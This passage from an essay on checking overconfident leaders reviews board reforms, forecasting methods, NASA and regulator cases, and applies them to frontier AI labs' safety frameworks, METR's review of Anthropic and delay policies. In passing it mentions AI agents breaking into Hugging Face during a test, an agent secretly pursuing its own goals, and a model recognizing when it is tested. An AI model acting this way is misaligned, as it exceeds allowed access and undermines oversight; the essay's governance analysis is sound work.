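Companies with strong boards may also hire careful leaders, so comparing strong and weak boards can't show how much boards themselves affect leaders' behavior. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allowed a better test because it forced change on boards that hadn't chosen it. Congress passed the law after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors, and the main stock exchanges then required independent directors to hold a majority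 of board seats.

*Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) compared changes after the law at companies with overconfident chief executives and at other companies. The comparison cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy. The paper identified overconfidence mainly from unexercised stock options.

An earlier version, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), found that before the law, more overconfident chief executives spent more on buildings and equipment. Afterward, this link was 74% weaker when the researchers compared companies within the same industry, and 63% weaker when they compared each company with its own past. After the law, companies with overconfident leaders also took less risk, paid higher dividends and had higher market values relative to their assets.

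The researchers then looked at companies that had already met the new board standards for years. Their overconfident chief executives showed no significant change on most measures. These companies also faced the law's other demands, such as making executives certify the accounts, so the contrast suggests that the board rules mattered. But only about a third of the data included the information needed for this test, so it could have missed a real effect.

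Profits are weaker evidence than investment. In *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015), the accounting professor Karla Johnstone reported that after the law, companies with overconfident chief executives still used accounting choices to make their earnings look better. She concluded that these choices explained at least some of the improvement in operating performance. They wouldn't explain why the companies invested less.

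Investors' immediate reaction to these companies' takeovers didn't improve significantly after the law either, although the takeovers' long-term results did improve. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues also found, in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, that overconfident executives made shareholder lawsuits more likely, but that this effect was weaker after the law.

### Boards strong enough to say no

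Kolasinski and Li (2013), in *Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?*, studied how boards affect takeovers. They classed a chief executive as overconfident if he was about to buy his own company's shares and lose money relative to the market. They classed a board as strong if it had between four and 12 members, most of them outsiders.

The 2011 version, *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, gives the size of the effect. The table shows how much an overconfident chief executive multiplied the odds of a takeover:

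| Type of takeover | Other boards | Strong boards |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| In a different industry | 2.24 | 1.49 |

The first difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the second was significant. A majority of independent directors had no significant effect on its own, perhaps because they have less influence on very large boards. Strong boards didn't hold back chief executives who made money buying their own companies' shares, so they seem to have restrained mainly the leaders who were wrong.

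In Kolasinski and Li's study, strong boards reduced the number of takeovers by overconfident leaders, but not how badly investors received them. No law or other outside event forced the boards to change, so Kolasinski and Li checked whether features such as a company's complexity or its chief executive's power could explain the reduction. Accounting for these features barely changed the result, but this rules out hidden causes less well than studying a forced change would. For example, strong boards may avoid hiring the most reckless candidates.

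These chief executives also seemed to become more cautious after losing their own money. After their share purchases went badly, they became less likely than others to buy companies in different industries. The finance chiefs who misjudged the stock market learned much less from their errors, but they suffered no personal loss.

### Board reforms in Britain and elsewhere

In December 1992, Britain's Cadbury Report recommended that every listed company have at least three outside directors and give the jobs of chief executive and chairman to different people. *Board Structure and Acquirer Performance* (Dahya, Golubov and colleagues, 2013) found that, among companies that made takeovers, the share that met both recommendations rose from 29% in the four years before the report to 54% in the four years after it.

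The final version, *Governance mandates, outside directors, and acquirer performance* (2016), found that replacing one insider with an outsider on a seven-person board was associated with stock returns 1.6 percentage points higher when the company announced a takeover of another listed company. That is a large difference, given that the average return on such announcements was −0.7%. It found no such benefit when the target was private. The researchers suggest that outside directors worry more about their reputations when the press covers a deal, and takeovers of listed companies got about seven times as much coverage as takeovers of private ones.

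To separate cause from correlation, Dahya and colleagues isolated the part of the increase in outside directors that followed the report. This reduces the worry that good companies simply attract outsiders. The method works less well if something else, such as Britain's recovery from recession, improved takeovers at the same time.

The Higgs Report of 2003 went further and asked for outsiders to hold at least half the board seats. The benefit was smaller this time, and in the study's 2013 version it wasn't statistically significant for takeovers of listed companies alone. But there were only 46 of these takeovers, and the average share of outsiders at acquiring companies rose only from 49.6% to 50.5%. The earlier reform may already have produced most of the benefit, or the later one may have changed too little to have a measurable effect.

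Sudden deaths are a cleaner test because companies don't plan them. In a 2010 study that Dahya and colleagues describe, Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Nielsen found that a company's stock fell when an outside director died unexpectedly. When a director was an outsider at one company and an insider at another, the company where they were an outsider lost more value.

Studies of reforms in other countries found similar results. *Global board reforms and corporate acquisition performance* (2024) found that, across 31 countries, acquiring companies' returns rose after reforms of board independence, but not after reforms that made audit committees independent or split the jobs of chief executive and chairman. *Board Reforms and Firm Value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2015) found that companies' market values rose after board reforms in 41 countries.

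Adding outsiders doesn't always help, though. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. Performance improved where the outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they couldn't. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) found that boards whose independent directors did a lot of committee work monitored executives better but gave weaker strategic advice, and their companies made worse acquisitions. Strategic Management Society's *Overconfident CEOs are more apt to pursue breakthrough innovations* also warns that a powerful board without expertise can do harm.

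Outsiders would probably find it hard to learn about a frontier lab's business, since much of what matters is secret, technical and only months old. Adding them to the lab's board could therefore backfire unless they had their own staff or another way to check what executives told them.

### Starting from the record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting restricts the forecast itself. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended predicting a project's result from how similar projects had turned out, since people who study only their own plan tend to overlook ways it could go wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, later helped turn this into a procedure:

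1. Find a group of similar projects that are already finished.
2. Calculate how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate.
3. Choose an acceptable chance of going over budget, and raise the new estimate by the percentage that would have kept that share of past projects within budget.

In 2004 Britain's Department for Transport published these increases, or "uplifts":

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
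|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |

Edinburgh was then planning a tram line and expected construction to cost about £255 million. Its planners added 25% for surprises, which brought the total to about £320 million. The rail uplifts put the budget at £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. The tram line that opened in 2014 cost £776 million. Its route differed from the one in the estimate and prices had risen, but even the larger uplift seems to have been too small.

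Norway has a related system with a better record. Since 2000, outside consultants have checked the estimated cost of every large state project before parliament sets its budget. They compare each project with past ones and analyze its particular risks. Parliament usually sets a budget that has about an 85% chance of being enough, and roughly four in five finished projects have stayed within budget, which is close to the intended rate.

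A project can far exceed its budget even with a large allowance for surprises. Britain's HS2 railway had a 2013 budget of £42.6 billion, including £14.4 billion for contingencies, but by early 2020 a government review estimated that it could cost £106 billion, partly because of inflation.

In 2016 Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on real projects and found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and duration best. Better forecasts don't necessarily make projects cheaper. A larger budget reduces the measured overrun even if the project costs just as much, and managers who know about the extra money may spend it. Better forecasts could still help a government avoid approving projects that were worthwhile only at the original, lower estimate.

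The method needs enough finished projects that resemble the new one. Britain's rail uplifts were based on 46 projects. Planners who want a low estimate can also choose a flattering comparison, such as ordinary railways for a high-speed line with long tunnels. For a disaster that has never happened, there may be no useful comparison group. A run of successes can also make the danger look smaller than it is.

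### What the space shuttle taught NASA about authority

NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that managers and engineers disagreed about the risk by a factor of about a thousand:

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
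|---|---|
| NASA managers before the accident | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers before the accident | About 1 in 100 |
| NASA's 2011 reconstruction of the early flights | About 1 in 10 |
| Actual record, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. Their 24 successful flights couldn't justify that estimate. Even if the risk of losing a shuttle had been 12% per flight, NASA would have had about a 5% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

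Earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that failed on *Challenger*, were a better basis for estimating the risk. A safety official had looked at nearly 2,900 of these flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate below 1 in 100 might be possible with great care, but not 1 in 1,000.

The engineers also had too little authority. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold could stiffen the rubber seals. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. It was 36°F at liftoff, and a seal failed.

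In January 2003, foam struck the shuttle *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers stopped the requests, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. Investigators found that the same managers were responsible for schedule, cost and safety. They also found that engineers had to prove there was a danger, when managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

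The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding, to control safety requirements and decide on every exception. NASA gave its engineering and safety organizations separate lines of authority and created an independent engineering center to examine difficult problems. It also made dissent more formal.

The new arrangement faced an early test in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* because more foam might come off. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely.

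The episode shows the difference between a right to object and a veto, though it doesn't prove Griffin right. The objections reached him, and he had to answer them openly, but he could still go ahead. NASA flew 22 missions after *Columbia* without losing another crew. The chance of that was 78% if the risk per flight was 1 in 90, as NASA estimated for the last flights, and 64% if it was 1 in 50. We therefore can't tell from this record how much the new authority helped, especially since NASA had also changed the foam and begun inspecting shuttles in orbit.

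### Regulators that can refuse permission

Unlike NASA's engineers, nuclear and aviation regulators can stop a project however confident its leaders are, because a company can't legally operate a reactor or sell a new type of airliner without their approval.

Regulators have refused to license projects even when refusal was expensive. In January 1984, a licensing board of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to let the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois operate, because it had no confidence in the checks on the contractors' work. The owner had already spent billions of dollars. The plant got its license later that year, after further inspections.

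But regulators can yield to the companies they regulate. In 2001 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared to order the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator asked for more time, and the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the operator's costs had influenced the decision to allow the delay.

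Regulators may also depend on the judgment of the company they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second plane crashed in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346.

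In the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, a single company mistakenly goes ahead with a system worth −1 about 16% of the time. If a regulator with equally good judgment must also approve the system, this falls to 2.5% when their errors are independent, but only to 6.3% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A regulator that relies on the company's tests and staff is therefore much less useful, because it tends to make the same errors as the company.

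The same rule also blocks good projects. A single company would go ahead with a system worth +1 about 84% of the time, but this falls to 71% when an independent regulator must also approve. The public sees accidents more easily than the benefits of projects that never happened, so regulators may become too cautious. Requiring permission makes most sense when a mistaken approval could do much more damage than a mistaken refusal.

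Commercial flying has become extremely safe under this system, but aircraft, training and accident investigation improved too. There is no similar unregulated industry to compare it with, so these cases mainly show how permission works and how it fails.

### Having to explain a decision

A weaker constraint is to make leaders justify their decisions to someone. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that it doesn't reliably improve judgment. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. Because they don't know what the audience wants to hear, they look for weaknesses in their own thinking before someone else does.

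Requiring people to justify their judgments works better when they know about the requirement in advance. In a 1987 experiment, Tetlock and Jae Il Kim asked people to predict how strangers had answered a personality test. Knowing from the start that they would have to justify their predictions made people more accurate and less overconfident, but finding out only after seeing the evidence did not help. People tend to defend positions they have already committed to, and to move toward an audience's view when they know what it is.

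What people have to justify also matters. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had people invest in one of two products, learn that it was doing badly, and decide how much more to spend on it. Those who expected others to judge how they decided were less likely to keep spending on their first choice than those who expected to be judged on results. People judged only on results may keep spending in the hope of proving their first decision right.

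A chief executive who announces a decision and then defends it to investors faces nearly the worst form of accountability, because he has already committed himself, he knows what they hope to hear, and they will judge him mainly by the share price.

Judging people by results can work when results come quickly and often. In 2017 Welton Chang and colleagues reported on a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand volunteers. Those held accountable for accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped other people's forecasts. Volunteers accountable for both got some of each benefit.

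The tournament had hundreds of questions and regular scores, while Simonson and Staw's participants had one failing investment to rescue. A decision to release a dangerous technology is more like the investment decision, so before deciding, leaders should have to explain their reasoning to people who haven't already taken a side.

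## Which remedies fit frontier AI companies

Written estimates, scoring and comparison with past cases are the remedies with the strongest evidence, and they work best on forecasts that people make often and can soon check. At a frontier lab, they suit work such as predicting test results and schedules. The lab's most dangerous decisions are rare, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. When a decision risks catastrophe, the lab also needs someone outside its leadership who can see the evidence and block it.

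In the most thorough public test of outside review, the evaluation organization METR found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR had no power to block the company's decisions, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

### Five questions about fit

A remedy that worked at a car company or a space agency may fail at a frontier lab. Five questions help to predict whether it will:

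1. Does feedback arrive in time? A safety team learns within days whether a model passed a test, but a failed safeguard can go unnoticed for much longer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filtering of chemical and biological requests that the company had missed.
2. Is there a class of similar cases? Labs have finished many training runs, but they have little experience with models that greatly speed up work on their successors.
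3. Is the checker independent? People who rely on the leaders for their jobs or their information will tend to share the leaders' mistakes.
4. Can the checker stop the decision? NASA's chief engineer could object to a launch in 2006 but couldn't prevent it.
5. Does the remedy survive competition and secrecy? Leaders may drop a check that costs them weeks, or withhold the evidence it needs.

Almost nobody has tested these remedies inside a lab, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on the five questions.

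| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Fit at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Separate written estimates, then averaging | Strong, from many experiments | Good for forecasts the lab can score, but can't correct a shared mistake |
| Calibration training | Good for people who keep forecasting | Partial, since leaders' forecasts rarely get scored |
| Premortems | Lower confidence, little evidence of better decisions | Partial, and only if somebody tests the objections |
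| Prediction markets | Fairly good, from three companies | Good for schedules and test results, useless for catastrophes |
| Forecasts based on similar past cases | Good for construction projects | Good for delays, poor for new kinds of risk |
| More outside directors | Moderate, from laws that forced boards to change | Poor unless they have their own staff and access |
| Permission from a regulator | Mostly individual cases | Good if the regulator doesn't depend on the lab's own tests |
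| Outside review of risk reports | One thorough test | Good at finding errors, but can't stop a decision |
| Fixed delays | No evidence of better judgment | Partial, since the same people still decide |
| Liability insurance | Mixed, from other industries | Partial, and useless for losses nobody survives to claim |
| Proof that decision-makers understand the safety case | None yet | Promising if someone independent does the testing |

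The remedies with the best evidence mostly improve people's estimates, while those that could stop a bad decision have weaker evidence. This is partly because researchers can randomly assign students to a training course but can't randomly assign regulators to companies. If a lab waited for equally good evidence before adopting the second kind of remedy, its forecasts would improve but no one would have the power to act on them.

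### What the companies' safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions, and who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a research organization, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

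Many of the lowest scores were for checks on the companies' own leaders:

| Check | Scores | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Median of 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Management risk committee | Median of 0% | G42, 90% |
| Internal audit | 0% at seven of the twelve | Microsoft, 50% |
| Risk oversight by the board | 10% or less at nine of the twelve | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% at all twelve | None |

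Even a high score doesn't guarantee an independent check. Anthropic earned its 75% for having a "responsible scaling officer," who approves decisions to train and release models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the officer is Sam McCandlish. He is also one of the seven co-founders who share control of the company. He presumably understands the models better than most outsiders could, but he would have to question the confidence of a group he belongs to.

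OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. However, OpenAI's framework allowed its leaders to "make decisions without the SAG's participation." The board could reverse those decisions, so it is the stronger check on paper. But the board's failed attempt to remove Altman shows how hard it can be to use a formal power against a popular chief executive.

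Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, so a company with good private procedures could score badly, and one that ignores its own policy could score well. They also calculated that a company would score 75% on governance if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion, compared with a median of 20%. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk officers and auditors, so most AI companies could improve their governance just by copying what others already do. Measuring the risk of a new AI model is harder, because the methods may not exist yet.

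Later versions of the frameworks haven't all been stronger. While Stelling and colleagues were writing, Anthropic released a version that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind and xAI also revised their frameworks during the study. Some of the three companies' changes made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear explanation. OpenAI has since added more reviews.

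The law may give companies a reason to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, and a company can avoid the fine by making only vague promises. The fine is probably too small to stop a company from breaking a promise. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

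### How METR tested Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The number matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it under two conditions:

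- The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI plausibly caused the acceleration, as opposed to something like more computing power.

METR (2026) had already found problems in Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no."

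METR then studied Anthropic's research for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for information and remove anything confidential from the published version. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

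Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depended on how they measured progress:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
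| Analysis including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These figures apply to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Progress on open-ended work could be slower. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

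Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on the project, reasoned as follows:

- Overall progress also depends on computing power, which AI didn't speed up. To double it, AI would have to make research methods improve two to three times as fast.
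- Better methods depend on experiments as well as on researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the work would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- New ideas get harder to find, so the speed-up needed by now might be about ten times.

All these steps are rough, but they show why a lab shouldn't use its staff's impressions as a direct measure of overall progress.

### What Anthropic left out in August

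METR also compared the public version of the August report with a private one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

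The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. If the true figure was as likely to be above 1.97 as below it, and the uncertainty was about as wide as METR's, the chance that it exceeded 2 would be about 48%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, so its own probability would have been somewhat lower, but still far from the flat "not yet" it gave the public.

On its own, the public sentence looks like overprecision. The private version suggests that its writers knew how uncertain they were, so the main fault may have been in what Anthropic told the public. Calibration training wouldn't fix that, but an outsider who can read both versions might.

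METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had presumably seen METR's findings by then, since it had decided what to remove from them, but outsiders can't tell whether the findings changed its mind.

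### What the redactions hid

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The company's reason was that confidential details could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what had been redacted, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal." McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

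Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions could also hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell which. One solution is to show the evidence to someone with legal authority who won't pass it on to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

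METR's assessment did well on independence. Mowshowitz writes that the team hadn't expected a large acceleration, so it probably wasn't just confirming what it already believed. The assessment did worse on timing, because it was published 16 weeks after July 15. If Anthropic was working twice as fast as before during those weeks, then by the time the public could read the assessment, the company had made progress that would have taken about 32 weeks at its old pace.

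The assessment also depended on Anthropic's consent. A lab with more to hide might not have invited METR, so we can't tell from one cooperative company how well voluntary review would work across the industry. Still, METR found a misleading public statement that a reader of the published report couldn't have identified. Most of the remedies in the table have achieved less than that at a frontier lab.

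### Anthropic's delays

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

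Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research would continue during the delay, so researchers could start training in January with better methods.

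*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period after every new AI model would delay superintelligence. The estimated delay is 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. If there were six more generations of AI models and all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the delay would be 84 days. The estimate is less than half of that because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

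These are outputs of a model, and nobody can check them yet. But short waits would have to be very valuable to matter much. The mathematician Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an international agreement (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

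The training delay could still make the next model safer if Anthropic uses the time to fix weaknesses. It is less useful against overconfidence, because the people who chose to delay will also decide when to end it, and a leader who is too certain of his beliefs might spend six weeks confirming them.

Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ..." That is surely true, but a leader who overestimated his own control would also think so. A fixed waiting period would correct that leader's overconfidence only if someone else could extend it after finding a problem.

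### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

OpenAI has put more emphasis on gates, points where a model can't go further until it passes a review. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument might be that the model can't do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try.

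Reviewing a model before staff can use it addresses a gap in safety testing. Alan Chan of GovAI, a research institute, told reporters in September that models inside the labs may not have had much safety testing, and that companies' published tests may not reflect how they use those models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

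Gates and safety cases can also shift the burden of proof. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. Under a safety case, the people who want to go ahead must show that the system is safe, and a missing test counts against them. But this works only if a reviewer can reject a weak case. If the same leaders write the case, judge it and approve the model, they may just use it to justify a decision they have already made.

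| Measure | Does it give time to think? | Does it change who can object? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Yes, at least six weeks | No |
| Anthropic's wait after training | Yes, 14 days | No |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | Some | Yes, if reviewers can refuse |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Some | Somewhat, by giving critics specific claims to attack |
| Evaluators working inside a lab | No | Yes, but they may have no power to stop anything |

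Evaluators inside a lab could correct some of the weaknesses of METR's assessment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed a law that would give them access similar to employees'. They could then raise a problem while a decision was still open, rather than months later in a published report. They would be most useful if they also had the right to take objections to someone who can overrule the chief executive.

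### Insurance against founders' optimism

Insurance could change an overconfident founder's behavior even if he stays overconfident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists overconfident, optimistic founders among the reasons AI companies may take too little care. An insurer would base the premium on its own estimate of the risk, and could refuse to cover a company that skipped basic precautions.

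Suppose an accident would cost a company $10 billion. The founder puts the chance at 0.1% a year, and the insurer puts it at 1%. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve the chance. By the founder's estimate, it is worth only $5 million a year, so he won't buy it. But if the insurer sets the premium at its own estimate of the expected loss, the safeguard cuts the premium from $100 million to $50 million a year. The company then saves $30 million a year after paying for the safeguard, so the founder has reason to buy it even though he still thinks the insurer is far too pessimistic.

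The same founder wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily, because he thinks it costs ten times what it should. Trout therefore recommends legally requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks. Trout thinks the best insurer would be a specialized monopoly, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. He would not let a company meet the requirement just by setting up its own insurer.

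A single insurer would avoid the underpricing that competition can encourage. If several insurers estimate the risk and the company picks the cheapest, the most optimistic one will tend to win the business, just as overoptimistic bidders tend to win takeovers. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers underpricing risk to gain market share. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others, though rivals with the same blind spots might agree on a price that is too low.

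Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. It reduces harm only if the insurer monitors its customers well enough to outweigh this effect. Trout cites examples of insurers funding safety research and enforcing safety codes, but also of insurers encouraging companies to comply superficially or hide information.

Insurers also have few past accidents to help them estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and no policy can compensate people for human extinction. Insurance therefore seems better suited to large but survivable disasters, such as an AI system damaging many companies' computers. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which may make him more hopeful about insurance, although he says his employer didn't fund the research.

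### Showing that decision-makers understand the risk

A good safety case won't help much if the person who approves the model doesn't understand the case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this is becoming more likely, as companies hurry and AI writes documents that look coherent even when nobody understands them.

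They propose that each decision-maker write a "personal understanding statement," which claims that she understands enough to make the decision and gives evidence for it. The statement covers four subjects:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and where people will use it
- the decision and its consequences
- why she is framing the decision this way and not another

For each subject, the decision-maker has to show that she can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise her view. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters. For example, a chief executive might have to predict what would happen if a model learned to recognize when it was being tested, and name the result that would make him withdraw his approval.

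Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In one, a fictional robotics company considers using an AI coding agent that might secretly pursue its own goals. The other is the argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. They wrote the required descriptions and designed tests of understanding, and found that doing so improved the safety argument. But nobody has taken the tests, so there is no evidence yet that they identify people who don't understand a decision or that they lead to better decisions.

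In Heath and Gonzalez's experiments, people became more confident after building a case for their position. Chief executives who spend a week preparing to defend an approval might likewise become surer of it but no better informed. The requirement to challenge the argument and list what they don't understand may offset this. The requirement would probably help more if they had to meet it before choosing a side, and if the examiner didn't work for them.

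The predictions are the most useful part because a lab could score the ones about test results. A poor record on those would be a reason to put less trust in a leader's predictions about catastrophes, which nobody can score.

### Would more checks just help less careful rivals?

The most common objection to these checks is that they slow down the companies that adopt them, and that if careful companies fall behind, reckless ones will build the most powerful systems. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead.

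The objection is strong when a check takes a lot of time, but many don't. Writing down estimates before a meeting takes minutes, and METR did its interviews and analysis while Anthropic continued its research. Longer delays have been possible too. Anthropic postponed its next training run without waiting for its rivals, weeks after Mowshowitz concluded from its October filing that it wouldn't slow down on its own.

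Caution may also help a company commercially, because customers and employees may prefer a company they trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top," in which AI companies compete on safety. But a company that wants to be trusted has a reason to look careful whether or not it is, so the argument depends on outsiders who can tell the difference.

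The best way to handle checks that would set a company back is to require them of every company. If a regulator must approve every frontier model, a careful company loses less of its lead because its rivals have to wait too. Required approval also helps with the unilateralist's curse, since the most optimistic company can no longer go ahead alone. Such rules are hard to enforce across borders, which is why the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for enforcing them.

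Without common rules, companies can justify weaker precautions by pointing to their competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer had already created a similar danger without equivalent safeguards. Each company could then weaken its precautions in response to the others, without evidence that the technology was safer.

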